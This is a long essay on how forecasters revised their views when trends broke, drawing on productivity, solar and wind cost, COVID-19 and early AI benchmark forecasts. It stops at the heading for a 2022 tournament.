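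Lahiri and Sheng (2010) show in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement* that the uncertainty of a panel of forecasters equals their disagreement plus the variability they expect from future shocks that affect all of them. Disagreement is a reasonable substitute for uncertainty when those shocks are likely to be small, as they are over short horizons in stable times, but a poor one when the environment is unstable.

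Ignoring disagreement would also be a mistake. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2022) argue in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster* that a policymaker should treat the consensus as no more certain than the forecast of a randomly chosen panel member, and that uncertainty should include disagreement. The consensus can also remain stable while opinions diverge. Ahn and Farmer note that during the Great Recession average expectations of long-run inflation stayed low and fairly stable, while disagreement matched or exceeded its levels of the early 1990s, when inflation was high and volatile.

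Even total variance describes only what forecasters believe. Their actual errors follow a similar formula:

average squared error = (error of the consensus)² + variance of forecasts across people

Heavier reliance on a prior can narrow disagreement among forecasters while making their consensus less accurate. Suppose three forecasters share a prior of 10, the truth is 30, and their private readings are 25, 30 and 35. If they put a weight of 0.8 on the prior and 0.2 on their own readings, they forecast 13, 14 and 15. The range is 2 points, and the consensus is 16 points too low. If they raise the weight on the prior to 0.95, they forecast 10.75, 11 and 11.25. The range shrinks to half a point, and the consensus is now 19 points too low.

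## How forecasters handled earlier technological change

Forecasters who keep their long-run view through a recession or an earthquake are usually right, because recessions end and towns rebuild. But a change in technology may last for decades. The best evidence on how forecasters handle lasting changes comes from forecasts of US productivity and expert estimates of the future cost of solar and wind power.

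### Two turning points in US productivity

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, depends heavily on technology over long periods. In the United States it grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, about 1.5% in the 1970s, and nearly 3% again in the late 1990s. In *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004) collected forecasts of long-run growth published at the time to find out how quickly economists noticed these changes.

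The Council of Economic Advisers, which reports to the US president, left the most consistent record of forecasts for the 1970s. It put long-run growth at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979, so its forecasts took most of the decade to reflect the slowdown. Economists now date the later acceleration to the mid-1990s, but forecasts changed little until 1999 and then rose sharply. The table shows forecasts of long-run growth, in % a year, made at the start of each year.

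| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters (average) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Edge and colleagues found that one simple rule tracks the forecasts in both episodes well. It is the Kalman filter, the version of Bayes' rule for quantities that drift:

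new forecast = old forecast + λ × (latest year's growth − old forecast)

Here λ (lambda) is the weight on news, so the weight on the prior is 1 − λ. A λ of about 0.10 fits the Survey of Professional Forecasters best. At that value, the forecaster closes a tenth of the remaining gap each year, so after n years she has absorbed 1 − 0.9ⁿ of a lasting change, which is 41% after five years. The table shows what happens if growth rises permanently from 1.5% to 3%, leaving out noise.

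| Years since the change | Share absorbed | Forecast of long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.65% |
| 3 | 27% | 1.91% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.11% |
| 10 | 65% | 2.48% |
| 20 | 88% | 2.82% |

The rule uses only past productivity figures, yet it matches even the small dips in the survey in 1997 and 2002. With a λ of 0.22, the rule's forecasts would have moved too much, rising by 1.7 points between 1995 and 2004, when the published forecasts rose by only about 1 point.

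A constant λ fits so well that there is no sign that forecasters gave their priors more or less weight when the trend changed. But the evidence is thin, with only ten annual forecasts from the 1990s episode and seven from the 1970s. The survey average could also hide people who changed their minds abruptly at different times, as in the example of Ortoleva's switching rule. The council's own record looks a little like such an abrupt change, since it kept its estimate at 2.1% in 1977 and 1978, then cut it to 1.5% in a single year after a detailed reassessment.

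### Was the lag reasonable?

The standard deviation of annual productivity growth is about as large as the shifts in its trend, so one year of growth at the new average is only about 1.6 times as likely after a shift as before it. Five such years together are about 12 times as likely, which is fairly strong evidence of a shift, but collecting it takes five years.

The early figures were also badly wrong. The government first put 1996 productivity growth at 0.7%, then revised it to 2.5% two years later. In early 1997, the official data showed a slowdown. When Edge and colleagues gave their filter the corrected figures, its estimates rose gradually in the late 1990s. With the figures available at the time, the filter reproduced the flat forecasts and the jump in 2000, which followed a major revision of the national accounts. That revision included a change in how the government measured output,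 which members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters said had added about 0.2 percentage points to their long-run growth estimates.

A λ of 0.10 is the correct weight if the trend typically drifts each year by about a tenth as much as growth fluctuates around it. Edge and colleagues derived a similar value, 0.115, from an earlier statistical estimate. Such estimates have wide margins of error, which can include a λ of zero. They also come from revised data, and first-published figures deserve less weight because they contain more errors.

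The lag was therefore a reasonable response to the published productivity figures, but it is less clear that it was reasonable given everything forecasters could have known. A rule based on past productivity alone tracks their forecasts closely, which suggests that they made little use of other evidence, such as developments in the computer industry. The rule also assumes that the trend drifts slightly every year, but the actual shifts were nearly ten times as large as the yearly drift that would justify a λ of 0.10. A forecaster who had assigned even a small probability to a rare, large break could have revised their forecasts faster once good data arrived.

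### Solar power and the forecasters who doubted the trend

Solar power is a different case, because many forecasters got its costs wrong even though they followed a fairly steady trend. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that the average cost of solar power has fallen to about a hundredth of its level in the 1980s. Panel costs have fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that forecasters could have predicted the decline much earlier by extrapolating, but that the few people who tried this received little attention.

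Forecasters usually extrapolate costs in one of two ways. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. If that total doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, the two laws give the same forecast, but they diverge when production growth slows.

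*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies by hindcasting, or making forecasts from old data and comparing them with what happened next. Wright's law did best. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) added error ranges to a version of Moore's law in which random shocks to cost accumulate over time, and found that the ranges worked well across many technologies. It then forecast that solar panels would probably keep getting about 10% cheaper each year, a rate that would bring a $1 panel down to 35 cents in ten years.

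*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct comparison of experts with trends. It compares the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019 with expert forecasts and with trend forecasts made from earlier data, at most ten years ahead. Each forecast had a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost nine times in ten. According to CMCC's summary of the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the trend models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The trend models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies.

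Both methods still overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. All six technologies were exposed to those changes, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to six independent ones. The researchers warn against concluding that trend models are better in general.

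Official and industry forecasts have a similar record. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* (2019), a trade press article, argued that the International Energy Agency's solar forecasts had fallen so far below actual installations that they should carry a warning. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that put the price of electric truck batteries at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, in line with the agency's predictions. Battery packs reached that price in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

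Some of these misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* notes that many energy projections describe what would happen under particular policies and are not meant as predictions. It adds that even projections meant to be realistic are often wrong.

A forecaster whose prior was the long-run trend in solar costs would have done well, while one whose prior was that solar power would remain expensive, or that its progress would soon slow, would have done badly. The solar forecasters' mistake was therefore their choice of prior, not too much trust in the past. Advice to rely less on priors would have helped those who expected high costs or slowing progress, but hurt those who expected the trend to continue.

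### Wind power and a change of pace

Onshore wind is a better example of a break, because costs fell much faster than their own trend. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, compared actual costs with forecasts from their 2015 survey of 163 experts. The experts had given a central forecast for the cost of electricity from a typical new project, and a low forecast that they thought costs had only a 10% chance of falling below. Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 28–36% onshore and 28–49% offshore. These declines were far larger than in the typical expert's low forecast, and the vast majority of the experts underestimated them.

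The experts were all forecasting the same few outcomes, so their errors were not independent. Even if each expert had been perfectly calibrated, costs would have fallen below their low forecasts about one time in ten, and most of them would then have been wrong together. One such surprise is evidence that their ranges were too narrow, but it is much weaker evidence than 163 separate misses would be.

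Some of the surprise came from cheaper loans and steel, changes outside the industry that the survey had told experts to ignore. Wiser and colleagues estimate that these changes explain only a small part of the gap, perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. They suggest that competitive auctions for contracts, which put pressure on costs, and the growth in turbine size mattered more. The experts had named larger turbines as the main source of savings but expected them to arrive more slowly. In five years, turbines achieved 44–48% of the growth in size that the experts had forecast for the 16 years to 2030.

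Extrapolation would have done no better than the experts onshore. For decades, each doubling of the world's onshore wind capacity had cut costs by 10–20%, and the experts' central forecast was consistent with that. From 2014 to 2019, each doubling cut costs by 35–46%. Offshore, extrapolation would have done worse than the experts, because some studies showed costs rising significantly between 2000 and 2014. Because the experts knew what engineers were working on, they correctly predicted that offshore costs would start to fall, though they didn't expect them to fall so fast.

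In 2020, Wiser and colleagues surveyed 140 experts, who expected costs to fall by roughly the same percentages as the 2015 panel had, but from a much lower starting point. Their central forecasts for 2050 were lower than the 2015 panel's by 43% for onshore wind and 54% for ordinary offshore wind. The onshore forecasts implied that costs would fall by about 13% with each doubling of cumulative capacity, close to the old long-run rate. The experts fully accepted the new costs but did not expect them to keep falling at the recent pace.

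They may well have been right. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but that the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen in almost three decades of data. If turbines make up 50 of a total cost of 100 and get 4% cheaper each year, they will cost 22 after 20 years, but the total will still be 72. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar power, which cost more than ten times as much as wind in 1980, falls to about $8 by 2050.

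The experts whose 2015 forecasts for the next five years were most accurate had given lower central and low estimates, with a wider gap between the two. Experts with broad knowledge of the onshore industry did better than specialists in particular components, while the type of organisation they worked for made no difference. Forecasts may also improve if researchers ask experts about a technology's characteristics instead of its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 test in which experts rated how complex a technology's design was and how much it had to be customised. The researchers then projected its costs from the record of technologies with similar ratings. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. The test used known outcomes, so it may overstate the method's accuracy.

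### How often technologies jump

A forecaster who sees a surprising result needs a starting estimate of how often trends really break. The largest attempt to estimate this is AI Impacts' historical study of 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. AI Impacts called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

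AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends it studied, and ten events produced them. On average, each trend had about 0.001 such jumps per year, or one every thousand years. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. It may still have missed some jumps, because it studied certain trends over only short periods.

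At that rate, the chance of a large jump on one measure in the next decade is about 1%. A forecaster should therefore demand strong evidence before believing that a particular measure has jumped ahead by a century's worth of progress. Someone who watches many measures should be less surprised to see a jump somewhere, because with 20 unrelated measures the chance of at least one in a decade is about 18%.

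The low rate does not justify confidence that the pace of progress will stay the same. Wiser and colleagues say that onshore wind costs fell two to four times as fast with each doubling of capacity as they had before. If capacity had grown at its usual speed, five years would have brought 10 to 20 years of progress at the earlier rate. US productivity growth roughly doubled in the 1990s, so five years produced roughly ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Forecasters anticipated neither change, though both were far smaller than a jump of 100 years.

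The threshold is also much harder to reach in a fast-moving field. If performance doubles every two years, a century of progress is 50 doublings, or roughly a million-billion-fold improvement. Even a ten-year jump would require a sudden 32-fold gain. A technology improving this quickly could therefore change the world without producing a large discontinuity.

Smaller jumps were much more common. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 14 of those 20 had several. This is some reason to expect more jumps in a field that has already had one, although trends with longer records also had more time for jumps to occur.

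### When scepticism was right

Some famous advances changed trends less than their reputations suggest. AI Impacts found that penicillin did not put the decline in US syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend. It found the same for image-recognition error rates and AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known contest in 2012. However, the error-rate trend covered only two years of the contest, and AlexNet affected AI research in ways that error rates don't measure. An invention can also be a jump on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective.

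Predicted breakthroughs often disappoint as well. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the "breakthrough technologies" named by MIT's *Technology Review*. Only four had reached annual sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies the magazine did not pick had passed that mark, three of them with sales above $100 billion. Funk thinks the magazine paid too much attention to advances in science, which are only one route to a successful product.

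Sales are a crude test, because some technologies take decades to find a market and others are valuable without selling much. The magazine gave no probabilities, so we can't say how confident its editors were. Still, a reader who doubted every item on the lists would have been right about most of them as of 2017, but that doubt wouldn't have helped them spot the bigger successes elsewhere.

Forecasters can also err by extrapolating a fast trend for too long. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. With young technologies, the trend itself may be unclear. *The structure of technological learning*, which studied equipment for making hydrogen from water, found that equally defensible trend models gave very different cost forecasts,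 even when they assumed the same rate of learning.

Whether experts look too cautious or too hopeful also depends on which technologies a study covers. Researchers can test a cost trend only where someone recorded costs for many years, and people tend to keep recording the costs of technologies that succeed. A study of solar panels and batteries will therefore make experts look too cautious. *Technology Review*'s lists of promised breakthroughs include ideas that never became industries, so a study of those lists will make experts look too hopeful.

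### Why we know less about disagreement

These studies provide much more evidence on how wrong forecasters were than on whether their forecasts diverged. Very few panels followed the same people through a lasting change in technology. For the 2020 wind survey, Wiser and colleagues started from their earlier list of experts but removed many who had retired or left the industry and added many new ones. Only 22% of the people they contacted replied, compared with 34% in 2015. The later forecasts may be lower because experts changed their minds, because different experts answered, or both.

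The questions also changed. The 2015 survey offered a figure for current costs, which most respondents accepted, while the 2020 survey required everyone to supply their own. This change alone could have made the later answers more varied, so a wider spread would not have shown that the experts were relying on different priors. Meng and colleagues had a similar difficulty, because their expert forecasts came from separate surveys conducted between 2007 and 2016.

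For productivity, Edge and colleagues used the average forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has covered long-run productivity growth since 1992. Individual answers from early 1999 and early 2000 could show whether the average rose by 0.7 points because nearly everyone raised their estimate a little or because some forecasters abandoned their old estimate while others kept it.

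## What forecasters did in the COVID-19 pandemic

Economists took years to recognise that US productivity growth had changed, but in the spring of 2020 everyone knew within weeks that the pandemic had changed the world. Many forecasting panels were already running or started that spring, and researchers could soon compare most of their forecasts with outcomes. The pandemic therefore shows what forecasters do when a break is obvious and they only have to judge its size and duration.

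### Early forecasts of the disease

In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) ran 13 weekly surveys of US experts in modelling infectious disease from February to May 2020. Forty-one experts took part, with about 19 in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich combined the experts' probability distributions by averaging them with equal weights.

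In five of the surveys, between mid-March and early May, the experts forecast how many people in the US would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The panel's central forecasts ran from 150,000 to just over 250,000, and the reported toll was 336,802. The forecasts were too low, but even the lowest was about four times the yearly toll of seasonal flu, so the experts had not fallen back on an ordinary flu season. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 people in the US had died, the panel already put the chance of more than 250,000 deaths at about 45%. A computer model that the federal government used later that month predicted 81,000 deaths.

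The panel's ranges contained the final toll all five times, but they were very wide, with lower ends from 6,000 to 118,000 and upper ends from 517,000 to 1.7 million.

The experts did worse at first when forecasting how many cases authorities would report by the end of the same week, which sounds like an easier question. In the first four surveys, the panel's central forecast was on average 51% too low. Small mistakes about the pace of an epidemic quickly become large ones. If cases double every three days, they multiply by five in a week, but someone who expects them to double every six days will predict a 2.2-fold rise, and their forecast will be 55% too low. From the fifth survey on, the average error was only 2.5%, though errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average. By then the experts were getting weekly feedback on their earlier forecasts.

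The data were also misleading. The experts' central estimates of the share of infections detected by tests ranged from 6% to 16%. Some later studies suggest the true share may have been as low as 0.1% at first. Both the experts and the computer models of the time put total infections in early March at a hundredth to a thousandth of what most later studies found. Averaging a panel's forecasts can't correct a poor measurement that all its members rely on.

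### Experts and the public

In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) put four questions to 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public in April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Each person gave a best estimate for the end of the year and a range with a 75% chance of containing the true answer. If people had judged their uncertainty well, about 25% of the true answers would have fallen outside their ranges.

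| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome outside own range: experts | Outcome outside own range: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 64% | 90% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 60% | 92% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 58% | 90% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 43% | 80% |

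The first outcome is a count, but the others depend on a fatality rate that researchers at Imperial College London estimated in October 2020. As in the wind surveys, the experts' errors were not independent.

The public's forecasts were less accurate than the experts' and more confident. Even among the quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test, 84% gave a range for deaths that missed the outcome. In a German survey that Recchia and colleagues cite, the public's median forecast in mid-March for deaths by the end of the year proved too low 16 days later. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that the British people it surveyed in March 2020 also underestimated the pandemic's size and duration, although health workers did better than others. These people had seen the news and knew that something had changed, but they did not widen their ranges nearly enough.

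The American panel's ranges contained the death toll every time, while most of the British experts' ranges missed it. This is partly because each American range combined the forecasts of a whole panel, while each British range came from one expert. When overconfident experts disagree, their combined range can be about as wide as it should be. Suppose three experts expect 10,000 to 30,000 deaths, 20,000 to 50,000, and 60,000 to 120,000. If 75,000 people die, two of the three are wrong, but their combined distribution gave that outcome a fair chance.

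The American panel's ranges were not always wide enough. Recchia and colleagues point out that in mid-March the panel gave an 80% range of 7,061 to 24,180 cases by 22 March, but the count was 33,404. Its range for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061, more than the highest figure that 15 of the 18 experts had thought possible. McAndrew and Reich report that all 13 of the panel's 90% ranges for cases at the end of the week in which the forecast was made contained the outcome. The two results are compatible, because a 90% range is wider than an 80% one and the panel made its forecast for 29 March almost two weeks ahead.

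### The Forecast Hub at turning points

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a project of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collected weekly forecasts from dozens of modelling teams. It combined the forecasts from all eligible models into a single "ensemble" forecast, which for most of the pandemic was their median.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the ensemble with 27 other models that forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. One of the 27 was a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at last week's level. The ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's, on a score that penalises ranges for being wide and for missing the outcome. The best single model's error was 37% lower, while nine of the others failed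 to beat the baseline. The ensemble was rarely the best model for any particular forecast, but it was the only one that ranked in the better half more than three quarters of the time. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time.

The ensemble did much worse when the epidemic changed direction. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell within the ensemble's 95% ranges. Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on these periods, because that would favour models that constantly predict dramatic changes and are usually wrong.

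Forecasts of cases were even less reliable. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found that 95% ranges contained less than half of the outcomes while cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. Teams most often predicted a rise when cases were about to peak. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes the same tendency to miss the start of a wave and overshoot its peak. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the case ensemble was no better than a simple baseline three and four weeks ahead.

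These models were slow to react, but many extrapolated from recent weeks, and most did not rely on a long-run average. At a turning point, a prior formed only two weeks ago can be as misleading as one formed over decades. Suppose weekly cases run 100, 150, 225, 250 and 200. In the second week, a forecaster who expects cases to stay level predicts 150 for the third, far below the actual 225. In the third week, a forecaster who expects 50% growth to continue predicts 338 for the fourth, far above the actual 250.

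Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because people usually test positive weeks before they die, so a rise in deaths usually follows a rise in cases. There was no equally clear early sign of a rise in cases, and people may have had an advantage there because they could use news that the models left out. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two studies, one in Germany and Poland and one in Britain, in which people's combined forecasts tended to beat the models on cases but lost to the model ensemble on deaths.

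### Whether a good record helped

It seems obvious that an ensemble should give more weight to models that have recently done well. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, tested this with the Hub's forecasts. They took the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks and weighted them by this formula:

weight of a model ∝ exp(−θ × its recent error relative to the baseline)

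If θ (theta) is zero, all models get equal weight. If θ is 5, a model with a relative error of 0.6 gets 88% of the weight when combined with one whose relative error is 1. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the θ that would have worked best in the recent past.

Up to April 2021, weighting improved forecasts of both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues then kept their method unchanged and tested it on new forecasts until March 2022. Weighting still improved forecasts of deaths, where a few models were consistently good, but it made case forecasts worse.

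The Delta wave shows why. In July 2021 only one model in the Hub predicted that cases would grow rapidly. It had by far the best score at that point, so the weighted ensemble began to give it more weight. But the model kept predicting growth as the wave was ending, and a few weeks later it had the worst score of all. Its weight had increased because it predicted the start of the wave well, but by then the ensemble needed a model that could predict the end. The same thing happened with a different model in the Omicron wave.

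McAndrew and Reich found that weighting experts by past performance did not significantly improve accuracy, because the same experts were not consistently the most accurate. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance of combined*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) studied COVID-19 forecasts for five European countries and found no particular gain from choosing the models that had recently performed best. Adding more models helped, usually most as the number rose from two to four.

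Taking the median also protected the ensemble from bad data. In February 2021 Ohio reported a large spike in deaths that it later spread over earlier weeks, so the spike didn't reflect a change in the epidemic. Some models didn't adjust for the spike, and their forecasts for the state differed from the others' by orders of magnitude. Such extreme forecasts can badly distort an average but hardly affect a median. However, a median would also have been hardly affected by the one model that correctly predicted Delta's rapid growth.

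### Economists and the lockdowns

Economists had no comparable recession to learn from. The 37 forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) expected the US economy to grow by 2.0% in each of the next four years. By early April, business economists expected output to shrink at an annual rate of 26.5% in the second quarter. ThinkAdvisor (2020), a trade publication, reported that the five most optimistic forecasts were around −1% and the five most pessimistic around −50%. In May, the consensus for the second quarter in the Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) was −32.2%.

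The May forecast was almost exactly right. Output fell at an annual rate of 33%, or about 9.5% in a single quarter. The Richmond Fed (2021) notes that this was more than four times as large as any other quarterly drop since 1948. The quarter was already half over when the panel made the forecast, which made it easier to get right. Still, the panel had almost entirely replaced its earlier figure within three months.

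Economists surveyed every month kept up less well. Mitchell and Pearce (2023), in *The Wall Street Journal panel of economists*, found that the newspaper's panel underestimated the collapse and then underestimated the recovery until after it had happened. EconomicGreenfield's *The August 2020 Wall Street Journal Economic Forecast Survey* (2020), a blog post that quotes the newspaper, reports that the panel raised its forecast for third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 15.2% in July to 18.3% in August. The August forecast was still too low. Forecasters in the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) made a similar revision, from 10.6% to 19.1%.

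The panel revised its forecasts upward and outcomes still came in above them. This is the pattern the information-rigidity test is designed to detect, but one episode can't show that the panel was using its information badly. Mitchell and Pearce attribute the error partly to the unprecedented size of the government's stimulus and of the restrictions on movement. The Richmond Fed is more critical, arguing that different assumptions led to errors that might have been predictable at the time.

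Forecasts that depend on policy are hard to interpret, because two economists may disagree about the economy or only about how long a lockdown will last. In some of their questions about the disease, McAndrew and Reich separated these by asking for a forecast under each policy. In early May, their panel forecast that Texas would average 1,358 daily cases in mid-June if the state kept loosening restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas did loosen them, and the forecast under that condition was about 23% too low, compared with 54% for the other.

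### Disagreement and uncertainty

The European Central Bank surveyed 57 forecasters between 31 March and 7 April 2020. On average they cut their forecast for eurozone growth in 2020 by 6.6 percentage points, from about +1.1% to −5.5%. The ECB (2020) called revisions of this size unprecedented and noted that forecasters had adjusted more slowly in the financial crisis. One likely reason is that governments announced the lockdowns, whereas in 2008 forecasters had to work out from scattered data how far the damage had spread.

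Under the simple updating rule, forecasters would have revised much less. Suppose a forecaster had expected growth of 1.1%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and then estimated that lockdowns implied −6%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The rule would give her prior a weight of 0.8, so she would forecast −0.3%. The panel's forecast of −5.5% makes sense only if forecasters decided that their old view of 2020 no longer applied, which supports the view that large shocks lead forecasters to put less weight on their priors.

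Forecasters disagreed widely about growth, with a standard deviation across their forecasts of 2.1 percentage points for 2020 and 2.4 for 2021. Uncertainty about inflation in 2020 also rose, mainly because forecasters disagreed more, while their individual distributions widened much less. Different assumptions about lockdowns and recovery are a more plausible explanation for the disagreement than heavy reliance on old forecasts, since the average growth forecast had just moved far from its January level. A few forecasters who were slow to revise may still have added to the spread.

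Singapore's central bank has run a similar survey since 1999, so forecasts from the pandemic can be compared with those from the 2008–09 financial crisis. Errors in growth forecasts were larger in the pandemic than in normal times but smaller than in the financial crisis. Individual forecasters became much more uncertain about growth, and their uncertainty about the following year's growth reached a record. But they disagreed less about current-year growth than they had in 2008–09. Almost all their forecasts stayed within the government's published ranges. They may have been copying the government or relying on the same information.

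Inflation in Singapore is the more worrying case because the panel showed no signs of trouble. Forecasters' disagreement and individual uncertainty about inflation hardly changed in the pandemic, yet their forecasts for the current year had larger errors than in either normal times or the financial crisis.

### Near and distant forecasts

The eurozone forecasters barely changed their average long-term forecasts. They still expected inflation of 1.7% in 2024 and long-term growth of 1.4% a year. They may have been too attached to their long-run beliefs, or they may have correctly judged that the shock would pass.

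Their forecasts for the years between help to answer this. Compared with January, the forecasters cut growth by 6.6 points for 2020, then raised it by 3.1 points for 2021 and 0.3 for 2022. The increases added up to 3.4 points, and a full return to the economy's old path would have required about 6.6, so they treated roughly half of the loss as lasting. They expected output in 2024 to be about 3% lower than they had expected in January, and unemployment to be 0.4 points higher. This matches one of the possible futures for a technology described earlier, a jump in level with no change in the growth rate, which long-term growth forecasts alone would not show.

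American forecasts were similar. In May 2020 the Philadelphia Fed panel expected output to fall by 5.6% that year and then grow by between 2.2% and 4.1% in each of the next three years. Even growth of 4.1% every year would have left output in 2023 below the path the panel had expected in February.

The steady long-run growth forecasts therefore seem sensible, since a lockdown closes shops and factories but doesn't obviously change how fast productivity rises over a decade. If anything, the forecasters expected too much lasting damage. US output regained its pre-pandemic level in 2021. In July 2020, the Congressional Budget Office had predicted that this would happen by mid-2022 (CBO, 2020). In August, more than 60% of the business economists surveyed expected output to stay below its 2019 level until at least 2022 (Axios, *Most economists don't think U.S. GDP will recover from pandemic until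 2022*, 2020).

The inflation forecasts are harder to judge. The eurozone panel expected 1.4% inflation for 2022, but the actual rate was several times higher. Part of the surge came from the energy shock after Russia invaded Ukraine, which nobody could have inferred from the data of April 2020. But forecasters may also have trusted the central bank's target so much that little could have moved their average forecast. Their distributions did change, with uncertainty about long-term inflation rising to a new high in the ECB survey. The balance of risks also shifted sharply towards lower inflation, which was the wrong direction for the next few years.

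### Limits of the comparison with AI

Forecasters could learn from their errors more easily during the pandemic than they would during a jump in AI capability. Daily counts of cases and deaths let experts see within a week how wrong they had been. Someone forecasting what AI will do in 2040 may get new test scores every month, but these are only indirect evidence about that outcome.

COVID-19 was also a known kind of event. The virus was new, but epidemiologists had models of how infections spread and records of earlier outbreaks. They knew roughly what a wave looks like, even if they could not predict when it would peak. A forecaster who sees AI suddenly improve has no similar set of past cases for estimating how far the improvement will go.

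Most importantly, people expected the pandemic to end, so economists had a good reason to keep their long-run growth forecasts unchanged. There is no similar expectation that AI capability will return to its old trend after a jump. An expert who keeps her forecast for 2040 unchanged after such a jump needs a different reason, such as believing that the jump was a fluke or that she had already allowed for it.

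## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been since 2022

Most AI forecasts that have come due are about benchmarks, standard sets of problems for measuring what AI systems can do. Forecasters can learn fairly quickly from benchmark scores how wrong they were, as they could from case counts during the pandemic. Since 2022, these scores have usually risen faster than forecasters expected. Forecasters' record on AI's wider effects is more mixed.

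### The first benchmark contests

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of math contest problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3%, far out in the tail of their distribution (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*).

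Minerva, the model that set this record, came out on the day the question closed, so the forecast would have looked much better if the contest had ended a day earlier. The forecasters also expected too little progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but slightly too much on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate tampering.

Steinhardt then published a personal forecast for June 2023. The best MATH score that month, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of that forecast, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better, while Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU for the second year in a row. So some people were forecasting well a year after the first big miss, although two questions are too few to show much.

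### The 2022 tournament

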